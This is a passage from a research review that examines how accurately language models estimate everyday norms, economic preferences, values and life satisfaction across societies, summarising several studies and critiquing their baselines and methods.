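| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.44 |

The models underestimated differences between societies by more than half, and they were often wrong about which societies were more permissive. Correcting for chance variation in the survey and in the models' answers raises the correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40. The models also predicted that people would be stricter than they are (last column).

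The study does not compare the models with simply guessing the world average for every society, but its figures allow a rough estimate of the error that method would produce. For a typical scenario, the measured averages have a standard deviation of nearly 0.6 points across societies. Someone who knew each scenario's world average and always guessed it would therefore have an average error of a little under half a point, compared with 0.68 for the best model.

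This baseline has an unfair advantage, because the models also had to estimate the world averages. Correcting each model's average for every scenario would remove that advantage. With this correction, the formula and the table's figures give a squared error of about 0.91 times the baseline's for Gemini, and 0.98 to 1.00 times for the others. So on average, these models' knowledge of how societies differ hardly improved their predictions.

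### Why a model can beat most locals and still miss the differences

The same models did well within individual societies, where their estimates had an average correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the survey across the 150 scenarios. Eriksson and colleagues also cite their earlier study of the United States, in which models estimated everyday norms more accurately than most human participants did.

These findings are compatible because ratings vary far more between situations than between societies. People almost everywhere think it is worse to laugh at a funeral than at a party. A model that captured only such shared judgments could predict the same ratings for all 90 societies and still have a high correlation within each one. A test in one country therefore cannot show whether the model predicts how that country differs from others.

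The researchers also compared the models with individual participants in all 90 societies. On average, Claude's estimates were closer to a society's averages than 82 per cent of participants' ratings were. The figure was 46 to 58 per cent for the other three models. But the participants were giving their own opinions, not predicting anyone else's, so the comparison shows how much individuals differ from their society's average more than how badly they predict it. The results also varied widely between societies, with GPT-5.4's estimates closer than 92 per cent of participants' ratings in one society and 2 per cent in another.

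When the prompt did not name a society, three of the models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude's ratings were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. Yet these ratings were not especially close to what Americans in the survey had said. The models seem to default to an idea of American norms that is only partly accurate.

### Kissing, flirting and reading the newspaper

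Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's average correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The other models had much the same strengths and weaknesses.

The survey asked what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would consider its main problem. The models were better at predicting how societies differed on behaviours that people called vulgar, even after the researchers accounted for how much societies disagreed about each one. They were not better at predicting differences for behaviours that people called inconsiderate. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences in vulgar behaviour. For example, a travel guide will warn visitors about kissing in public but probably won't mention newspapers. This explanation is tentative because it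 is based on only 15 behaviours.

If this explanation is right, a model might predict which countries like spicy food about as well as it predicts norms about kissing, because people write a lot about both. It might predict tastes in melodies or curved lines less well, as with norms about newspapers, because people write less about them.

The models' errors were smaller in more developed societies, but those societies also had more typical norms and drew sharper distinctions between scenarios, both of which make estimation easier. Accounting for these differences removed most of the link with development, so the smaller errors are weak evidence that models know more about rich countries. The researchers also measured the share of a society's departures from the world average that a model reproduces, where 1 would mean all of them. This share was 0.26 to 0.44 for Asian societies and 0.18 to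 0.29 for Western ones. A society close to the average is easier to predict, but it has less that is distinctive for a model to reproduce.

### Asking in another language or in other words

Participants took the survey in their own languages, while the main prompts to the models were in English. To check whether this mattered, Eriksson and colleagues repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies in local languages. The correlations rose by between 0.04 and 0.12. The models' predictions also varied more between societies, but the extra differences were not always correct. Claude's spread ratio doubled from 0.41 to 0.82, while its correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29.

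The researchers then asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. More than half of Claude's extra variation still appeared when the prompts about all four countries were in the same non-English language, so that part cannot have come from matching each country with its own language.

The comparison between Algeria and Saudi Arabia was especially clean because people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. If a model fully captured the measured differences between the two countries, a line fitted to its estimated differences would have a slope of 1. The slopes were between −0.02 and 0.10 with English prompts and between −0.19 and 0.06 with Arabic ones. The models therefore captured almost none of the differences in everyday norms, and prompting in Arabic did not help.

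Other changes to the prompt made little difference. The researchers asked directly how appropriate a behaviour was, without mentioning survey participants, and also tried a scale from 0 to 100. In every version, the average correlation was between 0.21 and 0.33, and the spread ratio was at most 0.55.

Models' answers to questions about their own values are much less stable. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models survey questions in slightly different formats, for example by reversing the order of the answer options or asking for the full text of an answer instead of its label. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human answers. A researcher using such a survey to find which country's values a model shares might therefore get a different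 country if the answer options were reversed.

Khan and colleagues also prompted models to adopt particular cultural perspectives, but the answers were erratic even with carefully optimised prompts. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025. The contrast with the norm study suggests that models give steadier answers when they estimate what other people think than when they state values themselves.

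### Looking back twenty years

Researchers had surveyed some of the same norms between 2000 and 2003, so Eriksson and colleagues could test whether models can estimate how norms have changed in 26 societies. They asked each model how people would rate 120 scenarios now and how people would have rated them twenty years earlier.

Gemini correctly predicted whether a scenario had become more or less acceptable 65 per cent of the time, and the other three models did so between 46 and 52 per cent of the time. Predicting that every scenario had become more acceptable would have been right 56 per cent of the time. Many of the models' correct predictions were about listening to music on headphones, which became ordinary once portable players and phones were common. Without the headphone scenarios, the correlation between estimated and measured change was 0.35 for Gemini and close to zero or slightly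 negative for the other three models.

This was a test of hindsight, since the models' training text covered the whole period. Predicting future changes would be harder. The two surveys also had different respondents, so some of the measured change may come from differences in who took part.

### How far to trust the survey

The survey was not representative of whole societies. On average, 70 per cent of a society's participants were students, and the average age was 28. Each society's average for a scenario typically came from 54 people. If models correctly estimated the norms of whole populations and the survey measured those of students, the models would look less accurate than they were.

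Eriksson and colleagues give several reasons to think this is not the main problem. On three questions about values, including belief in God, the results correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with those of representative surveys. Asking GPT-5 specifically about university students raised its correlation with the students' ratings only from 0.28 to 0.30. The averages for students alone were almost identical to those for the whole sample, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because students made up most of the sample and older villagers might give different ratings.

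Newer models have replaced all four models tested. GPT-5 and Gemini reasoned before answering, while GPT-5.4 did not and Claude's extended reasoning was off. The two that reasoned had slightly higher correlations, but the four models differ in too many other ways to attribute this to reasoning.

### Patience, risk and trust in 74 countries

Economic preferences are closer to tastes than norms are, because most of them concern what people would choose for themselves. The Global Preference Survey measured six of these preferences in representative samples: patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, and the tendencies to return favours and to punish unfairness. In one question, respondents choose between a certain payment and a 50 per cent chance of a larger one.

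*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* had eight models answer this survey in place of about 70,000 of the original participants, from 74 countries. Each prompt described one participant's age, gender, region, country and cognitive skills, usually in the local language, and the model answered as that person. In the terms used earlier, this was emulation, whereas the norm study used estimation.

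The models had modest success predicting individuals' preferences. Within countries, about 85 per cent of the correlations between predicted and measured preferences were positive, though for trust only 51 per cent were, about what chance would produce. Most of this success came from information about the person's gender, age and cognitive skills. Accounting for these removed 78 per cent of the statistical link between predicted and measured preferences, while accounting for country removed none. The models seem to have relied on general patterns, such as men taking more risks than women. They exaggerated some of these patterns, and all eight models overstated how much more altruistic women are than men.

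The models did worse with differences between countries than with findings about individuals. Richer countries tend to have more patient populations, with a correlation of 0.63 between patience and a measure of income per person. In the models' answers, the same correlation ranged from −0.29 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.29 for GPT-4o. Of 35 published findings about countries, GPT-4o reproduced 13 and GPT-4o mini reproduced one. Every model reproduced at least half of 18 findings about individuals.

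GPT-4o mini reproduced seven of the 35 country findings when prompted only in English, but just one when prompted in local languages. This seems to contradict the norm study, where local languages helped. However, a programming error affected some of the local-language answers, so the difference may not be due to language alone.

The human survey is an imperfect measure of preferences. Its country averages contain little noise, since two random halves of each country's participants give almost the same averages. It is less certain that the answers reflect what people do. *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe*, by Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues, compared survey answers with choices for real stakes among almost 2,000 people in five countries. Many answers correlated with behaviour, but the strength of the correlation varied and was not always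 large. Some of the models' failures may therefore be failures to predict how people in different countries answer questions, rather than what they prefer.

### A high correlation that partly predicts itself

*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) reaches a much more favourable conclusion about country differences. It used Claude 3.5 Haiku to predict how far people underestimate one another's willingness to give money to fight climate change, measured as the gap between the share of people who were willing and the share that people thought would be. Across 125 countries, the predicted and actual gaps had a correlation of 0.77.

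The prompt told Claude what share of people in each country were willing to give. The gap is that share minus people's guess of it, so the share appears both in Claude's predictions and in the values they are supposed to match. Suppose 80 per cent of people are willing in one country and 50 per cent in another, and people there guess 45 and 38 per cent. The gaps are 35 and 12 points. A predictor that is given the actual shares and assumes people in both countries guess 41 per cent gets gaps of 39 and 9 points. Its predictions look accurate, although they use no information about how beliefs differ between the two countries.

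Predicting the beliefs themselves is a better test. When given only a country's name, the four models had average errors ranging from 7.6 to 13 percentage points. Telling them how many people in the country were willing to give reduced the error to about 5.4 points for Claude and Llama 4 Maverick, but increased it for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. So the best predictions relied on a survey result from the same country.

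Powdthavee and Geiger also found smaller errors in countries with higher incomes and more internet access. Income and internet access each explained between 8 and 27 per cent of the variation in a model's errors. The audit of economic preferences found that models did better in richer countries with better digital infrastructure, but that the number of internet users made no difference. One would expect that number to matter if models simply needed more text from a country.

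### Training on some countries and testing on others

If models already know how countries differ but express it badly, training them on survey results should help. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, tried this with the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as family, religion and politics. Using data on 150 questions and 46 countries, they trained seven fairly small models to predict what share of people in a country choose each answer. They then tested the models on countries and questions not in the training data.

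As a further check, the country in each test question was replaced with a randomly chosen one. If a trained model scores as well with the wrong country as with the right one, it has learned how people in general answer surveys and nothing about how countries differ.

The table gives the results for one of the models, Llama 3 8B Instruct. A score of 1 means the predicted shares match the survey exactly.

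| Test | Before training | After training | After training, random country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.777 | 0.756 |
| African countries, familiar questions | 0.650 | 0.881 | 0.826 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.783 | 0.751 |
| Middle-income countries, familiar questions | 0.657 | 0.890 | 0.833 |
| Middle-income countries, new questions | 0.584 | 0.784 | 0.764 |

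Training helped a great deal, even though the training data included no African countries. This model's average score rose from 0.613 to 0.823 when the prompt named the right country and to 0.786 when it named a random one, so about four-fifths of the gain did not depend on naming the right country. For all seven trained models, naming the right country rather than a random one added between 0.015 and 0.037 to the average score, compared with at most 0.014 before training.

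Giving this model the right country improved its predictions more for familiar questions than for new ones. For a familiar question, the model could place a new country among the 46 others whose answers it already had, but for a new question it had only general information about the country. The test with new questions is therefore closer to predicting a preference that nobody has reported, and there the right country added only 0.02 to 0.03.

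The trained models also did better on a different survey, by the Pew Research Center. There, Llama picked a country's most common answer about 56 per cent of the time, up from about 46 per cent. Cao and colleagues found that even after training, the models' predictions varied less between countries than the survey results did.

### Missing knowledge, poor prompts or poor calibration?

Models might understate the differences between societies because they know little about each one, because the prompts fail to bring out what they know, or because they are bad at turning that knowledge into numbers. Eriksson and colleagues say their analyses cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the other studies make some more plausible than others.

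Correlations of about 0.3 are too low for the only problem to be turning knowledge into numbers. If it were, the results would have the right order and the wrong distances, like Model A's. Stretching the predictions of a model with a correlation of about 0.3 to the full measured spread would make its squared error about 1.4 times that of guessing the average. The models also don't predict small differences in general. Within a society, their ratings varied about one and a half times as much between scenarios as people's did, and in the experiments on Americans, GPT-4 overestimated the effects by about a factor of two.

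Models can flatten differences between people even when they have relevant knowledge. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) gave six recent models descriptions of 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories and had them predict how satisfied each person was with life. Among people with similar incomes, the predictions varied 24 to 60 per cent less than the real answers. Yet all six models correctly predicted that satisfaction rises with income and that it varies most among the poorest people.

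These differences are between individuals, where some flattening is unavoidable. Two people with the same age, job and income may differ greatly in how happy they are, but a predictor given only their descriptions has no basis for telling them apart. Likewise, if a model has no information that separates Algeria from Saudi Arabia, it can do no better than give similar estimates for both. A separate study of life satisfaction in 64 countries found that models also flattened the differences between countries.

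Better prompts would probably draw out some knowledge that models' answers don't currently show, since prompting in local languages raised the correlations in the norm study. But the improvement was small, and rewording the question changed little. Even training on thousands of survey results taught models much more about people in general than about particular countries. Models therefore most likely fail mainly because they lack the knowledge, at least for ordinary behaviour that people seldom write about.

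Researchers could test this more directly by giving a model a society's ratings for 100 of the scenarios and asking it to predict the other 50. If its correlation across societies rose sharply, that would mean the model could reason about cultures but had lacked the facts. The model would need to predict better than the average rating in neighbouring societies, a baseline that none of these studies used.

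### Are people any better?

People may be poor judges of national differences too. In a 2005 study, Antonio Terracciano and colleagues asked almost 4,000 people in 49 cultures what a typical member of their own culture was like, and compared the answers with average personality scores from the same cultures. People within a culture tended to agree about their national character, but their descriptions did not match the scores.

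The stereotypes could be more accurate than they appear, because people probably judge themselves and their acquaintances by local standards. Someone of average punctuality in a very punctual country might therefore get the same score as someone of average punctuality anywhere else.

But the climate survey found a large error that is harder to explain this way. Worldwide, 69 per cent of people said they would give 1 per cent of their income, while people guessed on average that only 43 per cent of their compatriots would. People may exaggerate their own generosity in surveys, but probably not enough to explain the whole gap.

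In both cases people were judging their own nation, which should be easier than judging another. The participants in the norm survey also rated only their own society, so there is no human score to compare with the models' correlations of 0.23 to 0.33. A fair comparison would give the same 150 scenarios to the models and to people from several countries, and ask them all about one country, such as Rwanda. It should include some people who have lived there and some who have only read about it, since a language model's knowledge of the country comes only from text.

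## How a model infers a preference it has not seen

Someone who has only read about Rwanda might still guess correctly what Rwandans think of a dish that no book mentions. They could guess from other Rwandan tastes, a similar dish, or a general idea of what Rwandans are like. If they visited, they could also learn by watching people eat. A language model can similarly use attitudes that tend to go together, descriptions in similar words, stereotypes, and examples or feedback. It might also assume that people do whatever is sensible, but that assumption fails for chili.

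Most of the experiments below vary the information given to a model and measure how its predictions change. They don't show what happens inside the model, and a single prediction may draw on several kinds of information.

### Attitudes that go together

Americans who want their government to prioritise climate change also tend to think that more guns are bad for society. Neither view implies the other, and the two have almost no words in common. But someone who knows which opinions tend to go together in American politics can predict one from the other.

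Ma and Powell, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, tested whether GPT-4o's predictions reflect such bundles. They asked 376 Americans how much they agreed with 64 statements and calculated the correlation between the answers to every pair of statements. The correlation was 0.58 for climate change and guns. They then gave GPT-4o an imaginary person's answer to one statement, on a five-point scale, and had it predict that person's answer to another. They repeated this for all five possible answers and calculated the correlation the predictions implied.

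The implied correlations closely followed the real ones, with a correlation of 0.80 across all 2,016 pairs. GPT-4o might have achieved this by matching statements that sound alike, so Ma and Powell also measured the similarity of each pair using embeddings, which represent similar texts with similar lists of numbers. For pairs of dissimilar statements, the correlation was still 0.77.

However, the implied correlations were far too strong. Most were close to −1 or 1, while the real ones ranged from −0.65 to 0.76. This is partly because each implied correlation was calculated from only five predictions. If GPT-4o predicted answers of 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 as the other answer went from 1 to 5, the correlation would be 0.87, even though the predictions differed by at most one point.

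Other research also suggests that models exaggerate how closely people's characteristics go together. Powdthavee cites a study of many social science datasets, which found that these links were often stronger in model-generated answers than in real ones. The study's term for this is "typological reasoning", because it reduces varied individuals to simple social types. In Powdthavee's own data, all six models overstated how steeply life satisfaction rises with income, by 10 to 31 per cent.

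Ma and Powell also had GPT-4o predict each participant's answer to a statement from that person's answers to eight other statements. In one version, the eight were the statements most similar to the one being predicted. In the other, they were dissimilar statements whose answers correlated most strongly with the answer being predicted. They used a statistical model trained on the participants' answers to estimate the best accuracy anyone could achieve.

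| Information about the person | GPT-4o exactly right | Trained statistical model exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to eight similar statements | 45.2 per cent | 49.6 per cent |
| Answers to eight dissimilar statements | 41.9 per cent | 45.5 per cent |

The chance level was 29.4 per cent. GPT-4o achieved about 78 per cent of the possible improvement over chance in both versions, so it could make a useful prediction without similar statements.

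But the researchers needed the participants' answers to find out which dissimilar statements to use. If a people has not been asked about a preference, there are no answers to show which of their other attitudes go with it. Americans also often write about which political opinions belong together, so GPT-4o's training data probably described many of these links. It is much less likely to have described links between the tastes of a people who seldom write about themselves.

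### Survey topics left out of training

Training a model on survey results can improve its predictions about topics that the training left out. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained four base models to predict what share of a group chose each answer to a survey question. The training data covered 3,229 questions from Pew surveys and 22 groups of Americans, such as Democrats or people living in the South.

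The training penalised each wrong prediction by the sum of p × log(p/q) over the possible answers, where p is the share of people who chose an answer and q is the predicted share. The penalty is largest when a model gives a low probability to an answer that many people chose. It therefore favours predictions that reflect disagreement within a group over predictions that put all the probability on the most popular answer.

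The researchers tested the models on about 500 Pew questions from surveys on other topics, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. They measured error as the share of misplaced answers, with near misses counting for less. These are the results for the largest model, Llama 3 70B:

| Prediction | Error on other Pew topics | Error on the General Social Survey |
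|---|---|---|
| Even split among the answers | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Untrained model with its best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Trained model | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Another sample of people from the same group | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The last row is a practical limit, because even two samples from the same group give slightly different answers. Training moved the model a good part of the way toward that limit.

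Training also helped with groups that were not in the training data. For a smaller Llama model, it removed an average of 46.7 per cent of the avoidable error for groups the model had trained on and 44.7 per cent for age groups, none of which it had trained on. The model had trained on only two levels of education, yet its predictions for six levels showed much the same pattern as people's answers, with neighbouring levels closest together. The untrained model's predictions did not show this pattern.

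The results are good for new questions and new groups, but the data are all opinions from one well-studied country. New issues in American politics often divide people along familiar party lines, so a model that knows where the parties stand has a good chance of predicting the answers. A taste for straight lines may have no such connection to anything else. Some of the Pew results may also have been in the text that the models read before this training, in which case the training could have taught them to report what they already knew. Suh and colleagues leave open why the method works so well on unfamiliar questions and when it might fail, and they did not test opinions that change over time.

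### Choosing between two lives

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* tested preferences instead of opinions. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave Americans pairs of short life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. One story is about Mia Cassopolis, a folk musician from Tennessee who tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis. The researchers wrote 28 basic stories and randomly varied details such as the person's income and age at death. They analysed 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, then gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs and told it that it was an adult American.

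The human survey results were unpublished when the researchers tested GPT-5.4, so the model could not have read them. Two people who saw the same pair of stories agreed about 61 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a randomly chosen person about 66 per cent of the time when it answered immediately and about 68 per cent when it reasoned first.

This doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 knows people better than they know themselves, because people's answers are noisy. When participants saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74 per cent of the time. The researchers estimate that people answer at random about 30 per cent of the time, and that on average 80 per cent of people truly prefer the more popular life in a pair. In a pair with those figures, 71 per cent of answers would favour the popular life (80 per cent of the 70 per cent who answer seriously, plus half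 of the rest). A predictor that always chose the popular life would therefore match a random person's answer 71 per cent of the time, while two people's answers would match only 59 per cent of the time.

After accounting for noise and disagreement, the researchers estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in 86 per cent of pairs when it answered immediately and 92 per cent when it reasoned. The standard errors are about 12 percentage points, so the true figures could be quite different. Reasoning also moved the model further from people in how it weighed a longer life against income. It gave a longer life about 45 per cent more weight than people did when it answered immediately, and more than twice as much weight as they did when it reasoned.

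The study's results are less encouraging for predicting individual tastes. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and in another version added the person's answers to eight questions about attitudes such as those to risk, money and hardship at work. Neither version meaningfully improved its predictions. GPT-5.4 seems to have been able to predict what most Americans would choose, but not to use a person's other attitudes to predict when that person would choose differently. Alternatively, those eight answers may have little to do with which story a person will prefer.

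The study also doesn't show that GPT-5.4 can predict culturally contingent preferences. It included only Americans, and people almost everywhere would rather earn more and live longer. Giving the same stories to people in several countries would be a better test, especially if they disagreed about whether a life like Mia's, devoted to music and siblings but without marriage or children, was a good one.

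### Life satisfaction in 64 countries

When a model has learned nothing about how a preference relates to other attitudes, it may infer the preference from things that people describe in similar words. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, argue that this explains many of the errors models make about life satisfaction, which is a person's judgement of how their life is going, not a taste or a norm.

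The researchers took 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey. They gave four models a description of each person, including age, education, income, health, country and how much freedom the person felt they had. They then asked the models to predict that person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, mostly from 2024 and all small by current standards.

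The models' average errors ranged from 1.57 points for GPT and Llama to 1.80 for Gemma. Ordinary regression, which gives each characteristic a weight and adds up the results, had an error of 1.37. But the regression had the advantage of learning its weights from 80 per cent of the participants before predicting the rest. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (2025), the published version of the study, acknowledges that the language models had no access to the survey's answers about life satisfaction. The comparison therefore shows how much accuracy a model loses by relying on what it has read elsewhere, but not that regression is better at inferring something new.

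The models correctly predicted that richer and healthier people tend to be more satisfied, but they underestimated the importance of feeling free and overestimated the harm done by unemployment and poor health. Three of the four models predicted that satisfaction would rise strongly with education, but in the survey, education made little difference once the researchers accounted for things such as income and work. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that the models overestimated its effect because people often write about education as a sign of success.

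The models also understated the differences between countries, as models do for everyday norms. People's satisfaction in other countries differed from that of Americans with similar characteristics by −2.1 to 1.0 points, while the models' estimates were mostly between −0.5 and 0.5. Llama's were all within about 0.2 points of zero. People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru were more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest, but the models predicted no difference or the opposite.

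The models erred partly because they applied one pattern everywhere. In the survey, income made much more difference to people's satisfaction in less developed countries than in more developed ones. The models predicted nearly the same effect in both, so they underestimated it in less developed countries and overestimated it in more developed ones.

### Unicorn voices and dinosaur companions

To test whether models rely on similar wording, the researchers invented four pairs of characteristics that no model could have read about in connection with life satisfaction. They then had a language model write fake research papers about these characteristics. For one pair, the papers reported that people who listened to unicorn voices were more satisfied with life and people who had a dinosaur companion were less satisfied.

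Between the two ends of each pair, the researchers placed five further statements that the papers did not mention. They used embeddings to measure how similar the statements were, so that each scale moved gradually from one end to the other. These are two of the four scales:

| Step | Unicorn to dinosaur | Moondust to food |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (in the papers) | Listening to unicorn voices | Wearing only moondust clothes |
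| 2 | Hearing messages from mythical beings | Dressing in stardust |
| 3 | Detecting fairy whispers | Wearing clothes that shift with emotions |
| 4 | Sensing the secrets of legendary beings | Having drinks that make one glitter |
| 5 | Befriending creatures that speak in riddles | Eating fruit that pulses with energy |
| 6 | Keeping an ancient dragon | Tasting meals with swirling flavours |
| 7 (in the papers) | Having a dinosaur companion | Eating food that changes colour |

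The researchers added one of these statements to the description of a real survey participant and had a model predict that person's life satisfaction. Some models had the fake papers in their prompts. Others had papers with the two effects reversed, papers about unrelated inventions, or no papers.

The papers reported effects of 0.3 standard deviations in each direction. If a model applied the findings only to the two things in the papers, the effects at the seven steps would be 0.3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and −0.3. If it filled in the gap evenly, they would be 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3.

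GPT and Gemma filled the gap with predictions that changed smoothly along the scale. Llama's pattern was weaker and more erratic. Claude's predictions moved slightly in the same direction but did not differ significantly from those made without papers at any step. When the papers reported the opposite effects, the pattern reversed, so it did not come from a general belief that unicorns are nicer than dinosaurs. Papers about unrelated inventions did not produce this pattern.

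This is good evidence that some models extend a finding to similar things they have no information about. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the models rely on surface wording instead of understanding, because the statements on each scale become more alike in both wording and meaning. A person who believed the papers would reasonably expect fairy whispers to be nearly as pleasant as unicorn voices. Nobody can check whether the predictions were wrong, because the creatures are imaginary.

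A better test would separate wording from meaning. "Hot chili" and "hot chocolate" share a word, but many people enjoy chili for reasons closer to why they enjoy roller coasters. Researchers could tell a model that people in an imaginary culture love hot chili, then ask whether they would like hot chocolate and roller coasters. A model that relied on wording would change its prediction mainly for hot chocolate.

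Even sensible inferences from similar things can fail when a preference is contingent. For example, a model that extended the taboo on moray eels in the Fijian villages to freshwater eels would be wrong about most of the women there.

The researchers also told Claude, correctly, that people in sub-Saharan Africa are typically less satisfied with life than people in most other regions. Before this, Claude had predicted that people in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe were about as satisfied as similar Americans, or more so. Afterwards, its predictions for all four countries were lower and more accurate, though still too high. But its predictions also changed for countries the statement didn't mention, including some in Latin America.

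### When people fit the stereotype

A stereotype lets a model predict a preference from little more than a country's name. Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025), in *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, examined this using questions that people in 18 countries had posted on Yahoo! Answers. For each country, they used the number of questions on each of 16 topics to measure people's curiosity about it. They then had six models take on the perspective of each country and rank the topics from most to least interesting.

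The models did badly. Llama 3 8B's rankings had an average correlation of 0.17 with the human ones, and the other five models had negative correlations, down to −0.29 for GPT-4o. The researchers noticed that Llama did best in countries where people fitted the stereotype. Argentines and Brazilians asked a lot about family and entertainment, and the French asked about the arts, much as the model predicted. It did poorly on British users, who also asked more about the arts than about politics.

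This pattern is only an observation about a handful of countries, and how often people ask about a topic on a website is a strange measure of how much they care about it. Someone can care most about their family without asking strangers on the internet about it. The models ranked family and relationships highly, while people asked more about business and beauty, so part of the disagreement may reflect what the website was useful for.

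Borah and colleagues also compared the questions with seven expectations from older theories of culture, such as that Western societies are more individualistic. The human questions clearly matched two of the seven, Llama's three, and those written by Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Qwen none. These results do not support a general claim that models follow stereotypes more than people do. Four measures of question phrasing varied much more in the human data than in the models' questions, which supports the claim that models make countries too similar.

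Models may also be consistently biased about other cultures. *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which models tended to overestimate the moral concerns of people in Western countries and underestimate those of people elsewhere.

Stereotypes can be useful because many contain some truth. Someone who knew only that Mexicans are famous for liking spicy food would be right about most Mexicans. But someone who knew that Sichuan is famous for spicy food would probably rank it above Hunan, and the survey of ten areas of China found that people in the Hunan area ate spicy food more often. A stereotype also exists only if people have talked about it, so outsiders can't have one about a preference they have never noticed. A model might still guess that preference from a broader stereotype, such as the idea that a people is traditional.

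### Examples that fit two explanations

A model can also infer a preference from examples of what someone chose, but any set of choices fits more than one explanation. Suppose a patient always picks doctors who take time to explain treatments, and all of these doctors happen to work in family medicine. An assistant might conclude that the patient wants clear explanations or that they want family doctors.

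*Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) tests how models handle this problem. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues combined 11 values, such as fairness or not harming others, with 20 pairs of surface features, such as formal or informal language. In each set of examples, a user always chose an AI system with a certain value and surface feature over one with a different value and the opposite feature. The researchers then swapped the features, so the model had to predict whether the user would choose the system with the value they had chosen before or the one with the surface feature they had chosen before.

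The nine models chose the option that matched the user's apparent value only 30 per cent of the time, and every model did so less than half the time. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Reasoning step by step lowered the figure to 25 per cent, and telling the models to follow the underlying value raised it only to 33 per cent. The models did well on separate tasks in which the researchers told them which values the options represented, so their main difficulty was probably working out the value from the examples.

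Increasing the number of examples from five to 40 made almost no difference. The value and the feature appeared together in every example, so more examples didn't help show which of them explained the user's choices. One example in which the user chose an informal system with the right value would have been more informative than all the others.

For the same reason, the examples alone could not determine the right answer. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that following the value is not always the reasonable prediction. When they told people which value a user preferred, those people expected the user to act on it 91 per cent of the time, but they did not have to infer the value from examples. Without human results on the main test, it is hard to know how unusual the models' behaviour is. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

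For culturally contingent preferences, the surface feature may be what matters. The study's examples of shallow preferences include liking one colour or accent more than another, and many contingent tastes are like this. A family that always buys blue bowls from a potter who pays fair wages may care about the wages, or may simply like blue. A model that always inferred a deeper value would be wrong about people who like something for no further reason.

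### Learning a norm from how people react

Feedback can help a learner choose between explanations by showing what happens when the learner gets something wrong. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (Liu, Reichart and Korhonen, 2026) tested whether small models could learn norms this way. Its 1,264 scenes were set in China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. In each scene, a learner model tried to achieve a goal by talking to a character from that culture, played by a larger model. The character was not supposed to explain the local norms, and would not help unless the learner followed them.

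After each conversation, the larger model scored the learner's behaviour as 1 for following the norms, −1 for breaking them, or 0 for something in between. In the most successful version, the learner then wrote down the norms it had inferred and could consult these notes in later conversations. For example, it might write that people should offer a business card with both hands.

Each learner played the same scenes three times. All six models scored better when they kept notes. The best, Gemma4-E4B, averaged 0.34 in the second and third rounds with notes and 0.13 without them. But in those rounds it could consult its notes on the same scene, so it might have done well by remembering what worked.

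The scenes the learners had never played are therefore a better test. There, notes from other scenes in the same culture raised the average score by 0.12 for Gemma4-E4B and 0.06 for Qwen3-8B. These gains are small on a scale from −1 to 1, and Qwen did not improve in the Saudi scenes. Still, they suggest that a model can apply a norm learned in one situation to another.

Acting on a norm was often harder than knowing it. In two of the three model families, the smaller model's notes were about as close to the true norms as the larger one's, but the larger model usually behaved better. CulShield found a similar gap between knowing and acting for taboos.

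The norms came from published guides to the five cultures, so feedback may have helped the models retrieve what they had already learned in training. To rule this out, the researchers hid the character's culture and rewrote some norms so that they no longer matched any familiar culture, changing "pay respect to seniors" to "pay respect to children", for example. Across 15 such scenes, Gemma4-E4B's average score rose from −0.422 without notes to −0.033 with them. Even with notes, the model broke the invented norms slightly more often than it followed them. The experiment was small, and the improvement from round to round was not statistically significant.

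All the conversations were between language models, and another copy of the larger model did the scoring. When people checked 60 of its judgements, they accepted about 92 per cent. Real hosts might give much less useful feedback, because many would be too polite to show that a guest had offended them. Feedback about tastes could be even harder to read than feedback about norms. A host who dislikes a dish may praise it, and nobody is likely to punish a guest for wrongly guessing which dish the host enjoys.

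### A preference with no close relative in the data

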